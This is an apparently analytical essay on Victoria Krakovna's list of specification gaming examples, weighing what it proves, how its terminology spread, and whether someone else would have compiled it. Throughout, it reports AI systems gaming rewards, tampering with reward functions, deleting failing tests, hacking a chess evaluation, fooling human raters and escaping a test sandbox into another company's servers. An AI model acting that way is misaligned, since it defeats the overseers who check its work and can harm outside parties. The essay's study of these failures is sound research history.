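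Krakovna's fifty loopholes came from nearly as many different tasks, and a designer's chance of closing every loophole in a task depends on how many it has. Suppose a designer spots nine out of ten loopholes before training starts, and each is equally easy to miss. The chance of closing them all would be 59 percent for a task with five loopholes (0.9^5) and about half of one percent for a task with fifty (0.9^50). With only five, the designer could then watch the agent and fix whatever was left.

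The length of the list therefore doesn't show that patching fails within one task. Better evidence comes from designers who patched one loophole and then found another. Krcah changed how he scored jumping and got creatures that toppled over, and Ofria needed three attempts to stop his organisms from cheating a test. Popov's team found three separate failures in the Lego task. The DeepMind list mostly leaves out such sequences, although they would have supported Krakovna's conclusion better than the list's length does.

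The number of examples in the list makes it hard to blame the problem on a few careless designers. Amodei and colleagues anticipated that objection in 2016 and answered it by explaining what causes the problem. A robot that sees its goal through imperfect sensors can make its readings look better without improving the real situation, and any reward has to be computed somewhere that a capable agent might reach. This is a stronger argument than a count, because a designer who knows the cause knows where to look in the next task. The list doesn't sort its cases by cause, though somebody could use it to do so.

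A list of successful cheats also doesn't show how often cheating happens. Fifty cases would be alarming in a hundred experiments but trivial in a hundred thousand, and nobody knows how many experiments researchers ran. Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2020 that "These behaviours are common", mentioned their 60 or so examples in the same sentence, and later said that the list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem", though it demonstrates only the variety of cases. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which cites the list as having over 70 examples, is more careful. It finds strong evidence that AI systems will game their specifications to some degree, but notes that no known case had been catastrophic and leaves open whether the problem is serious enough to threaten humanity.

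The objection doesn't undermine Krakovna's main point, because she doesn't need a rate to show that designers keep overlooking loopholes. But people deciding how much to spend on the problem need a rate, and later researchers have tried to measure it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes reward hacking as "widely observed, but not yet systematically studied". Its experiments used nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game, and five led to agents that did worse by the true measure.

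One of the five cases involved cars joining a motorway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the reward was for average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge the car they controlled into the traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, even though the stopped car made no progress. Five out of nine is an actual proportion, but the researchers deliberately chose flawed rewards, so it isn't the rate in ordinary work.

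Tests of language models have the same limitation. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Cheating fell from 54 to 9 percent when agents had the option of stopping. No list of anecdotes could have revealed this, but most real tasks can be completed without cheating. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) calls the known cases "largely catalogued observationally" and instead uses an environment with a deliberate gap between the reward and the goal to measure exactly how well a remedy works.

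*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a stand-in reward unhackable if no change of behaviour that raises its expected value lowers the expected true reward. It proves that if an agent may mix its actions at random in any proportions, only trivial pairs of rewards pass this test, such as two that rank all behaviours identically or a pair in which one reward is the same for every behaviour. If the agent can choose from only a finite set of behaviours, some non-trivial pairs pass. The theorem shows that loopholes almost always exist, which fifty examples can't prove, but it doesn't show that an agent will find them.

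### What the 2020 article explained

The list itself barely explains why specification gaming happens. Krakovna and her eight co-authors explained it in the 2020 DeepMind post, which begins by distinguishing two goals. Someone who designs learning algorithms wants agents that are good at raising any score, so an ingenious exploit is a good sign. Someone who wants an agent to do a particular task, such as stacking blocks, also has to get the score right. This distinction partly reconciles the anthology's admiration for creative solutions with OpenAI's worry about faulty rewards, because the same ingenuity lets agents find creative solutions and exploit faulty rewards.

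They also argued that better algorithms make accurate specification more important, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss. The motorway experiment supports this, and *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found that more capable agents often earned higher rewards but got worse results. The Atari game Riverraid was an exception. The researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true measure was the game's score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints.

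The post gives several sources of misspecification, including poorly designed shaping, which it illustrates with the boat, and a badly described outcome, which it illustrates with the Lego task. In the Lego task, requiring only that the block's bottom face be high isn't enough to define a stack. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Turning the block over or lifting it somewhere else would then earn nothing, but an arm that held the block in the right place and never let go would still satisfy all three conditions.

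A reader of the post asked why the robot hadn't put the red block upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised its bottom face further. Krakovna replied that the reward did not increase with height. The agent received a fixed shaping reward for grasping the block once its bottom face was above 3 centimetres. Turning the block over was enough to get this reward, and stacking it upside down would have taken more work without increasing the reward. She promised to correct the description.

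Her reply suggests that the post has its two examples the wrong way round. The Lego robot exploited a shaping reward, whereas OpenAI's boat was rewarded for a score that described the desired outcome badly. Both of the post's explanations are sound, but they would be clearer with the examples swapped.

Learning the reward from human feedback can also go wrong. In one experiment, people judged videos of a simulated hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object. More feedback can correct such a mistake if the people giving feedback notice it.

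The post argues that simulator bugs are relevant to real systems. In one example, a simulated robot that should have walked hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The real world has no simulator bugs, but Krakovna and colleagues said that the underlying mistake was a false assumption about how the world works. A system that directs real traffic might likewise exploit a security hole in the routing software that its designers never considered. That example was hypothetical in 2020. In July 2026, designers' false assumption about real computers allowed two OpenAI models undergoing a test to break out of their restricted environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to fetch the solution.

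### Gaming and tampering

The last problem the post describes is reward tampering. Reward functions are stored on computers and preferences in people's heads, and an agent in the real world might change either. For example, a traffic system could give people good directions, or it could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. It would score well both ways, but nudging people would change the preferences it was supposed to serve.

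One LessWrong reader asked why false assumptions or tampering would matter if the reward perfectly captured what people wanted. Krakovna answered that even a perfect idea of the task has to be implemented. Designers still have to base the reward on correct assumptions about the environment and keep the agent from tampering with the reward. For example, a robot could alter the sensor that detects a stack even if the designers had captured the concept of a stack correctly.

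Krakovna distinguished gaming from tampering differently at different times. In an earlier LessWrong comment, she said that gaming exploits a reward that is incorrectly designed, whereas tampering exploits one that is incorrectly implemented or is part of the agent's environment. By that definition, the boat was gaming, while the Q\*bert agent that made the platforms blink and collected millions of points through a bug was tampering. In the 2020 post, however, she and her colleagues treated simulator bugs separately and said that an agent in a sealed simulator can't affect its task specification. By that account, the Q\*bert agent exploited a bug but didn't tamper.

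The later version is easier to apply, because it depends on whether the agent changed the reward or the information behind it. It also makes tampering one of the challenges within specification gaming, whereas the comment had treated the two as parallel categories. The tomato agent is still hard to classify, because the bucket leaves the reward function unchanged but falsifies its input. Leike and colleagues called this "a slightly different form of reward gaming".

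Krakovna also wrote in the comment that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of its reward channel. Her list already included the GenProg program that disabled the check by deleting the file of correct answers, though it didn't set its own score. Whether that counts as an example depends on how much control she meant.

Keeping the two ideas apart has helped researchers ask whether one leads to the other. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. This happened in less than 1 percent of attempts, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behavior. According to the review, such a series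 of tasks may not arise naturally.

### Which name prevailed

DeepMind's researchers kept using Krakovna's term, "specification gaming". Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) contrasted it with goal misgeneralisation in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the agent carries its skills into a new situation and pursues the wrong goal there. The older term was useful for distinguishing the failures that better rewards could fix.

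"Reward hacking" has become the main name in the wider field, and "specification gaming" is a common alternative. *AI Finds A Way* has a section called "Reward Hacking" that begins by giving "specification gaming" as a synonym. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts both names in a heading but defines only reward hacking, even though it recommends the DeepMind list as a "widely used catalog". Wikipedia's article is titled "Reward hacking" and mentions specification gaming in its first sentence.

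A study of language models playing chess shows how the names overlap. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* reports that o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, often hacked the test without any prompting when told to beat a chess engine. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* discusses this study under the heading "Reward hacking".

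Some writers still prefer Krakovna's term, "specification gaming". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses it as a section heading and links to a long list of examples. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gives the two names a single definition, whereas *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) treats them as related concepts and traces one to Krakovna and the other to Amodei. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses neither name and describes models as "cheating" on evaluations. Most of these papers cite the 2020 DeepMind post, and papers that cite it are more likely than others to use its vocabulary, so "specification gaming" is probably less common than this sample suggests.

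The older name, "reward hacking", fits language models less well in one respect, because a model may delete a failing test from a user's program after its training has ended, when it no longer receives a reward. In an online debate about the terms, one participant argued that "specification gaming" doesn't fit either, because the user asked for working code and the model didn't satisfy the literal request. Another replied that any scored evaluation is a specification, whether or not anyone trains the model on the score.

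*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the behaviour in the second way, as an action that the developers or users didn't intend but that scores highly on an evaluation. In one test, a customer service model is instructed to end each conversation by sending a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers compare how often it withholds the link from hostile and friendly customers. If it withheld the link from 40 percent of hostile customers and 10 percent of friendly ones (invented figures), they would count the difference of 30 percentage points as specification gaming and the rest as forgetfulness.

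## Measuring how far each collection travelled

The popularity of the term "specification gaming" is a poor measure of how many people used Krakovna's spreadsheet, because anyone can learn the term from the 2020 DeepMind post without opening the list. Better evidence comes from citations, press coverage, teaching and policy work, reuse of the entries as data, and users' own accounts. A citation shows that an author gave credit, though the work might have been the same without the collection. Press coverage shows that people had a chance to see a collection, and inclusion in a course or policy brief shows that somebody thought it was worth passing on. Copying the entries into a database shows that somebody wanted the contents. Users' accounts are the best evidence of what people did with a collection, but they come only from the few who wrote them.

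### Citations

A University of Colorado directory lists 113 citations for the journal version of the anthology by Lehman and colleagues. The record is undated but was online in June 2026. The true total is probably higher, because the preprint came out two years before the journal version and an index may count citations of the two separately. An article published in 2019, such as Manheim's on failures in multi-agent systems, could cite only the preprint.

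The directory covers only the university's own researchers, so it has no matching figures for OpenAI's boat-race post, the 2018 list or the 2020 DeepMind post. Nobody seems to have published counts for all four from one index on one date. The figure of 113 therefore can't show whether scholars cited the anthology more often than the others. The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from a handful of pages on Longterm Wiki, which in early 2026 cited the 2020 post on four pages and the 2018 post on two.

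A proper count would also require checking citations by hand. For example, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* cites "Krakovna et al., 2018" on side effects, meaning damage an agent does on the way to its goal. This is evidently a different paper, since Krakovna was the list's only author, but a search by surname and year would count it as a citation of the list.

Confusion between the list and the 2020 post is harder to sort out. Clawdemy's *References*, the reading list of an online course, calls the 2018 list "the field's go-to catalog" but gives the address of the 2020 post. Longterm Wiki's summary of the 2020 post says it compiles "a living list", which actually describes the spreadsheet. Krakovna's blog may have added to the confusion, because an update at the top of the 2018 post, in the copy kept by Longterm Wiki, recommends the 2020 post as "a more detailed introduction".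 A reader who found the list first might well follow that recommendation and cite the later article.

In an invented example, 100 papers cite the 2020 post, 75 for its definition or explanation and 25 for the examples on the list. Counting all 100 as uses of the list would give four times the true number, and counting none would miss 25 uses.

### The anthology in spring 2018

The anthology by Lehman and colleagues was the first of the collections to receive public attention. By 24 March 2018, about two weeks after the first version of the preprint, readers of the technology site Slashdot were discussing its stories. One liked the way evolution exposes requirements that a human expert would consider "too obvious to need to be stated". On 30 March a blogger reviewed the preprint and recommended its anecdotes for parties. The trade press covered it too, in The Next Web's *AI evolves solutions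 to environmental challenges just like living creatures do*.

The MetaFilter discussion *(they first learned to manipulate time to make this possible)*, which began on 17 April 2018, was about the anthology *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. It is easy to mistake for early attention to the DeepMind list, which was then two weeks old. The opening post named the anthology and quoted Janelle Shane, whose blog had just retold some of its stories. The discussion's title evidently refers to the soft robots that sank into the floor between time steps.

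One of the most popular comments on MetaFilter described a lift controller that was trained to minimise passengers' travel time and learned never to open its doors. This would be a clear example of specification gaming, but the commenter gave no source. Others discussed AI risk, and one explained the worry that a superintelligent system might be more like these agents than like a human. Another commenter pointed out that the tank story was probably a legend. Some members of the public therefore connected the anthology's examples to the safety argument without Krakovna's list.

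Improbable Research, which collects odd science, followed on 20 April. It picked the story of NERO, a game in which players put up walls to teach their robots to walk around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. In June, Lehman, Misevic and Clune were guests on *Digital Evolution* (2018), an episode of the programmers' podcast Software Engineering Daily. Its introduction suggested that discarding such anecdotes might mean missing lessons that matter as AI comes into wider use.

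### The DeepMind list in autumn 2018

National press coverage of the DeepMind list had begun by August 2018. In Wired, Simonite (2018) described Krakovna as a DeepMind research scientist who kept a crowdsourced list of "more than three dozen incidents". Krakovna explained that researchers didn't want to wait for such behaviour to appear in the real world.

The list then drew a burst of attention in November. GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, shows that Samuel Rødal posted a new link to it around 10 November. Hackaday, a site for people who build electronics, covered the list on 11 November, and the blog kottke.org and the culture site Boing Boing covered it the same month. Boing Boing's writer credited Kottke for the link, so not all of this coverage was independent.

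None of the three sites mentioned DeepMind. Two gave Krakovna some credit, but all three included stories that were also in the anthology.

| Site | Compiler named | Examples described | Known to be in the anthology |
|---|---|---|---|
| kottke.org | Nobody | 6 | 1 |
| Hackaday | "Victoria" | 3 | 2 |
| Boing Boing | Victoria Krakovna | 9 | 3 |

Hackaday's two examples were the tall creatures that gained speed by falling over and the networks that learned to eat every other mushroom. Boing Boing also included the mushrooms, along with the creatures that twitched to exploit errors in a simulator and the program that deleted the file of correct answers. MetaFilter's users had discussed the twitching and the deleted answers in April. A count of mentions of the anthology's title would miss the November readers. The list deserves some of the credit for reaching them, but so do the researchers who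 first told the stories.

In the same week, engineers on a mailing list about safety-critical systems discussed a "database" of AI cases with brief descriptions. They didn't name it, but the timing and the description fit Krakovna's spreadsheet. Dariusz Walter found the solutions ingenious and noted that none of the systems seemed to have broken a stated rule. He thought the fault lay in gaps and assumptions in the rules. Matthew Squair recalled an older safety engineering principle that people should judge safety against what they want rather than what they specified. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, connected this to the distinction between "ideal" and "revealed" specifications on the DeepMind safety team's blog.

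If the database was Krakovna's, the list had reached a profession that already knew the problem well from other machines. Walter's conclusion was very close to that of the Slashdot reader in March, who had read only about the anthology's cases. Readers seem to have been able to learn that lesson equally well from either collection.

### New submissions

Krakovna didn't say how many submissions the November attention brought, but the list's size at other times gives a rough upper limit. It grew from 30 examples in April 2018 to more than 36 by August, and by the time of LessWrong's review of its 2018 posts, readers had contributed 20 new ones. If nobody had removed many rows, at least seven of the additions came before the November coverage, so the coverage brought in at most 13. The real number is probably lower, because the review took place about a year after the coverage.

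People who read about the list also shared their own stories. A commenter on Boing Boing's *A catalog of ingenious cheats developed by machine-learning systems* had heard one from a Dutch roboticist whose team tried to teach soccer robots not to collide with opponents. One robot left the field. The commenter cited no paper or video, and neither copy of the spreadsheet includes the case. Press attention may have produced many such anecdotes for every one submitted through the form with a usable source.

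### Mistakes as tracers

A writer who mentions the boat race may have found it in OpenAI's post, Irpan's essay, the DeepMind list or the 2020 article. The mention alone doesn't show which source the writer used, but a mistake copied from that source sometimes does. Scholars of old manuscripts use shared errors in the same way to work out which copy a scribe used.

The mushroom example is the best way to tell which collection an article used. Between the list and the anthology, only the list's account involves pictures, so the November articles that describe pictures of mushrooms almost certainly got them from the list. The 2020 DeepMind post can be traced by a different detail, its description of OpenAI's boat as receiving a shaping reward for hitting green blocks.

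That wording appears in a post on the discussion site Hubski. The writer had come to the subject through a set of books of LessWrong essays from 2018. The post quotes the 2020 article's descriptions of the boat and the Lego robot, then six rows from the spreadsheet, including the Roomba that drove backwards. The writer calls all this an "article on specification gaming", although it combines two works published two years apart. A citation count would have to assign the writer to one of these works, although the writer evidently used both.

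Tracers don't work on accurate retellings, which contain no sign of their source. The method therefore detects careless borrowers more easily than careful ones. It also misses anyone who found a case on the list, followed the link and cited only the original paper, as a conscientious researcher should.

### What LessWrong's users said

In January 2020, LessWrong published the results of a vote on the best posts of 2018. Pace reported in *2018 Review* that DeepMind's list came ninth among the 20 posts about AI. That is a respectable result for three paragraphs and a link, but only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, and the median post received votes from 17 people. Two or three moderately strong votes could move a post about ten places in the full ranking of 75, which would be two or three places among the AI posts if they were spread evenly through it. The organisers also admitted in *2018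 Review* that they had not randomised the order of the posts during voting, which gave some posts more attention.

The written reviews are more useful than the rank. One reviewer often explained the basics of AI risk in conversation and used to make up an example on the spot. Even when the reviewer was confident that the example was representative, doubt about whether it had ever happened weakened the point. The list gave the reviewer real cases with sources. Another reviewer, writing under Krakovna's post, often saw people refer to the list and valued it as a "proof of concept" that something can go wrong.

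A third reviewer called the examples "an absolute blast" but didn't rate the post as important, because it seemed obvious that AI would behave like this. The list can only persuade people who don't already expect the behaviour, and they were probably scarce among the voters on a site where so many members worry about AI. None of these reviewers described a sceptic who changed their mind after seeing the list, although the first had used it in the sort of conversation where that might happen.

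Krakovna said she was pleasantly surprised by how widely people used the list. She thought this was partly because it was fun, and had seen many people post their favourite examples on Twitter. She also thought that the standard format made the list easy to refer to, and that contributors felt some ownership of it. These explanations are plausible, but the anthology was also fun, and it had plenty of readers without a spreadsheet or a form. The convenience of the format is easier to believe as an explanation, because the first reviewer described using the list as a handy reference.

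### Uses in research

Manheim used the list in a paper on failures that arise when several systems interact. The paper opens with failures of a single system and takes its examples from Krakovna: the robot that moved the table instead of the block, the Lego block turned upside down, and the sorting program that returned an empty list. These examples take up a few sentences and lead into the main subject.

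The main argument is that several agents are harder to deal with than one, and poker illustrates why. Without betting, a two-player game of Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals, and a three-player game has about 3,300 trillion. With betting, players must also work out what their opponents' bets reveal, allow for bluffs, and consider what their own bets give away. Any model simple enough to use will leave something out, and other agents can exploit that gap, deliberately or by accident.

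Manheim then defines five kinds of failure, including accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them didn't anticipate. Enron is a real case of deliberate exploitation. Some electricity markets set prices with a known algorithm, so a company that owns several power plants can time their maintenance to move prices in its favour. Neither the poker argument nor the five categories came from the list, and Manheim also cited the original papers for the opening examples. The list saved some searching and supplied a definition, but Manheim could have done the research without it.

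*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts specification gaming with goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the agent's goal is not. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps.

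During the test the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless. It kept collecting shields anyway and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to solve the problem, because the agent then met situations without monsters. The reward didn't need to change, so the case doesn't belong on a list of specification gaming, and the researchers had to build or find new examples instead of taking them from the spreadsheet.

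The paper used the idea of specification gaming as a contrast, which didn't require a collection of 60 cases. It is also weak evidence of the list's reach, because researchers naturally build on their own team's vocabulary. Krakovna is one of the paper's seven authors, and three of the others had co-written the 2020 DeepMind post with her.

Krakovna used the cases more directly in her own attempt to separate reward gaming from reward tampering. She needed a large, broad collection to be able to remark that no agent had yet gained control of its reward channel.

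### Teaching, policy and data

Teachers and policy writers often choose the boat example, as Broadview and CSET did. A single case with a video suits a short lesson better than a long table. The DeepMind list appears more often as further reading, as on Clawdemy's course page, where students can look up more examples after learning the idea. A reading list shows what a teacher recommended, but not how many students opened it.

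The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures, lists OpenAI's post about the boat as report 1140 under incident 65. Researchers can search for it there alongside other incidents, but it is only one case. Krakovna's spreadsheet is better suited to reuse because its rows have a common format. At least one person has stored them as a plain data file in a public code repository, though such copies don't show whether anyone has analysed the list.

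### Language models

Writers on language models still refer to the older collections, most often the 2020 DeepMind post. The papers from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier study new systems, so they mostly use the collections for a definition or some history.

Links on LessWrong show a similar pattern. By July 2026, 13 other posts and six comments had linked to Krakovna's 2018 post. These represent fewer than 19 independent users, since three of the links come from one discussion in September 2022 and two others from versions of the same essay. People who run new experiments on language models evidently still link to the list. Four of the 13 posts date from 2025 or 2026, including one about language models that behave like runaway optimisers in tests of balanced decision-making and another about a version of Milgram's obedience experiment in which language models gave the maximum electric shock.

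EA Crux Project's wiki article *Reward Hacking* recommends Krakovna's list as a comprehensive collection. For recent models, it uses tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents the company publishes with its models. The article's table describes Claude 4, for example, as "technically solving problems in subversive ways". This choice of sources makes sense because a laboratory can report how its current model behaves long before a volunteer adds a row to a spreadsheet. Their appearance alongside the list is not evidence that METR or Anthropic drew on it.

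Krakovna extended the spreadsheet to language models, but the later saved copy stops at 2023, so it is missing the reasoning models that hacked a chess test and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The saved copy covers a good deal about simulated robots and old video games but very little about how language models cheat now. The live spreadsheet may have gained entries since that copy was made.

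## Estimating what would have existed without DeepMind's list

Someone who used the DeepMind list in 2019 might have managed almost as well with Gwern's page, or with a list that someone else would have made by then. Counting the list's users therefore overstates what it added. It is fairer to compare what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without a given thing, person or organisation. The result depends heavily on which of these one assumes was absent.

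### Four different absences

| What is missing | What people could still use | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Any merged list | The separate collections | The value of merging them |
| Krakovna | A merged list by somebody else, if one appeared | How replaceable she was |
| Krakovna's job at DeepMind | A list she made while working elsewhere | What DeepMind added by employing her |
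| The 2020 DeepMind post | The spreadsheet and the 2018 post | What the later article added |

If nobody had merged the collections, a reader in April 2018 could still have found most of Krakovna's examples by opening Gwern's page, the anthology and a couple of other links. The reader would have had to pick out the cases of specification gaming and put up with several formats.

If only Krakovna had been absent, the effect on the list would have been smaller, because someone else might have merged the collections. But her research would also be missing, and probably the term "specification gaming", so a substitute might well have been a list of "reward hacking" examples. Those losses shouldn't count towards the list's value, though they matter in judging her career.

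If Krakovna had worked elsewhere, she might have made the list anyway, since she had made something similar before. In *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2016) sorted papers, talks and articles by topic, described many of them in a line or two, and asked readers to tell her what was missing. She posted it on her blog, and the Future of Life Institute published it in February 2016. Business Insider's report that DeepMind had hired her is undated, but it mentions the company's savings on Google's electricity bill, which became public that July, so the reading list came first. The current version has a section on reward gaming that includes OpenAI's boat race, which she must have added later. Her habit of making lists evidently didn't depend on DeepMind, though her interest in specification gaming may have grown there.

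If she had worked elsewhere, she would probably still have found a job in AI safety, because according to her Future of Life Institute profile, she became convinced during graduate school that it was important. If she had instead gone back to ordinary engineering, which she had once done at Google, she would have had less reason to read this literature and notice that the examples were scattered.

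Without the 2020 DeepMind post, people would still have had the list, the term and a definition, but not the longer explanation. Some users treated the article and the list as a pair. The top row of *Specification Gaming Examples*, a saved copy of the list, links to the article for more information, and whoever saved the copy took the definition from the article's first sentence. The link goes to the safety team's blog, where the team had also posted the article, so the explanation could have reached readers without DeepMind's main website, though probably fewer of them.

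### Was the list easy to replace?

Anyone could have merged the collections in spring 2018. Most of the cases were already on public lists, the first 50 entries took Krakovna only about ten hours, and Gwern was asking readers for more. *2017 AI risk literature review and charity* offers a useful test of replaceability, which is whether AI researchers with no concern for safety would probably have produced the same work. Much of the list's raw material was replaceable by this test, since Irpan was writing about the difficulties of reinforcement learning and Lehman's group was writing largely for biologists. The selection was less replaceable, because only somebody interested in badly stated objectives had a reason to pick out the cases of specification gaming.

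But a ten-hour task that anyone could do may stay undone for years if nobody thinks it is their job. Krakovna was surprised by how widely people used the list, and wondered what other easy and useful safety resources the field had neglected. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on innovation, concludes that the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people try them. If even Krakovna didn't expect much from the list, other people may not have thought it worth compiling.

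Nobody merged the collections before Krakovna did, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody else would have. Until February 2018 there was little to merge except Armstrong's short post, the boat race and whatever Gwern had gathered. The remaining collections appeared only weeks before hers, so others had almost no time to merge them. If someone else was planning a merged list for that summer, there would probably be no record of the plan.

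The need for upkeep is a better reason to think the list was hard to replace. Copying 30 examples takes an afternoon, but adding another a year later requires someone who is still interested. Even Krakovna's additions had almost stopped by 2021, and Gwern has arguably done better over the long run. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* now includes a Pokémon-playing agent that was penalised for losing battles and responded by not pressing the "continue" button after a loss. But Gwern's examples come at the end of a long essay about tanks, where a newcomer is less likely to look for them.

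Anyone could have set up a form like Krakovna's for free to collect cases. Getting people to fill it in is harder, and her position at DeepMind may have helped, because some of the cases came from colleagues there. But the anthology's open call also worked well, probably more because it offered co-authorship than because two of its organisers worked at Uber. Another compiler could have used the same method, at least within one research community.

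Somebody would quite likely have produced another list of 30 examples. It is much less certain that they would have restricted it to specification gaming, invited submissions and kept adding them for two years.

### Did the list displace others?

If Krakovna's list led other people to stop collecting, part of what she added only replaced work they would have done. The best evidence for this is the note at the top of *The many ways AIs behave badly*, in which Armstrong tells readers that Krakovna is maintaining a "centralized list". Almost the same sentence appears in the comments, so he probably took it from a reader. But the post is a summary of the anthology that describes six kinds of misbehaviour, and Armstrong doesn't present it as the start of a new collection. The note shows that the list drew readers away from his page, but it is only weak evidence that he would otherwise have gone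 on collecting.

The same comments show that a public post didn't always stop other LessWrong users from repeating it. Armstrong posted the anthology without noticing that another user had done so a month earlier. Someone later posted a new link to Krakovna's list, then asked whether to delete the post because the list was already on LessWrong. But sharing a link takes a minute, so these accidents don't show that two people would each have spent ten hours on a spreadsheet.

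AI Impacts published its page seven weeks before Krakovna's list and still calls it "highly incomplete". The group may have seen her list and decided that finishing its own was pointless, or it may have moved on to other work, as often happens with unfinished lists. Nothing on the page favours either explanation. The second would support the view that Krakovna was hard to replace, because the page would then be an example of how rarely people maintain such lists.

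Gwern's page is evidence against displacement, because Gwern evidently still thought it worthwhile to collect examples. Gwern went on to add several papers from 2019, and an account from 2020 of an image-colouring program that could often guess the original colours from the exact shade of grey. Krakovna's spreadsheet, the larger of the two lists, includes four of the 2019 cases, taken from Gwern.

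Researchers can measure displacement among scientific papers by comparing citations. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) uses the index D = (a − b) / (a + b + c), where a is the number of later papers that cite a new paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. D is high when people cite the new paper instead of the work it built on.

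The same calculation would work for the collections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 later works cite Krakovna's list alone, 10 cite it with an earlier collection, and 140 cite only the earlier collections. D would be 40/200, or 0.2, which is roughly the threshold that Li and colleagues set for a disruptive paper. Nobody seems to have counted these citations for the list. The anthology alone has more than a hundred citations, and most of the citing papers probably don't cite Krakovna's list, so the list is unlikely to have displaced the anthology among scholars. It may have done so among casual readers, whose reading doesn't show up in citations.

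### Why missing rivals prove little

No other general list of specification gaming seems to have become as widely known since 2018. This may be because nobody else would have made one, or because anyone who thought of it found Krakovna's list and did something else. New Things Under the Sun describes the same difficulty in measuring rediscovery, because the people most able to repeat a discovery are also the most likely to hear about it and stop.

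According to John Hedley Brooke in the London Review of Books, the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that a discovery with a single discoverer is usually a "forestalled" multiple, meaning that others would have made it if the first person hadn't. If Darwin had not published on evolution, somebody else would have, and Alfred Russel Wallace very nearly did.

But this argument can explain away any missing rival. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". One would expect no rivals to the DeepMind list after April 2018 whether or not a substitute had been on the way, so their absence shouldn't change an estimate much.

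Cases in which later researchers couldn't have known about earlier work are more informative. They show that rediscovery does happen but can take decades. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recalls Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries stayed unknown after his death until other people made them again. In a Cold War example, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck for 20 years on a kind of problem that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively, and nobody he asked in America could help.

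Patents give some idea of how strongly publication discourages repetition. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, but in 2000 it began publishing most of them after 18 months. According to research described in New Things Under the Sun, this reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 percent. Krakovna's list probably discouraged a larger share of potential rivals, because a second spreadsheet with the same examples is of little use, whereas an inventor can often narrow an overlapping application and still get a patent.

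### How often people duplicate each other's work

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to the problem. Both conditions arguably held for a merged list in April 2018. But Merton warned that this inevitability depends on conditions that researchers still understand poorly. Historians usually know who made a discovery but seldom how many others were trying, so they can't tell how many people must work on a problem before somebody is likely to solve it.

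Merton also distinguished routine problems, which a scientist can solve by working on them seriously, from basic ones, which many able people may fail to solve. Merging lists is clearly routine. Krakovna was very unlikely to fail once she decided to do it, so the uncertainty is almost entirely about whether anyone else would have decided to.

Measured rates of duplication in ordinary research are low. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, so other researchers can see when two teams have worked on the same protein. This happened with 2.9 percent of proteins. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If the scientists surveyed were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.

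A yearly chance of 3 percent adds up to only 6 percent over two years and 46 percent over twenty. For important work, which attracts more competitors, New Things Under the Sun uses an illustrative 10 percent a year, or 19 percent over two years. A researcher who simply applied these rates to the DeepMind list would conclude that a substitute was unlikely to appear in time to be much use.

There are good reasons to expect a higher rate of independent duplication for compilations, at least short ones, than for scientific discoveries. They take little effort to make, and three other collections had appeared in the seven weeks before Krakovna's. On the other hand, scientists compete to be first because the first discoverer gets most of the credit, and compilers have less career incentive to do so. Merton saw disputes over priority as a sign that several people had been close to the same discovery,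 and there seems to have been no such dispute over Krakovna's list.

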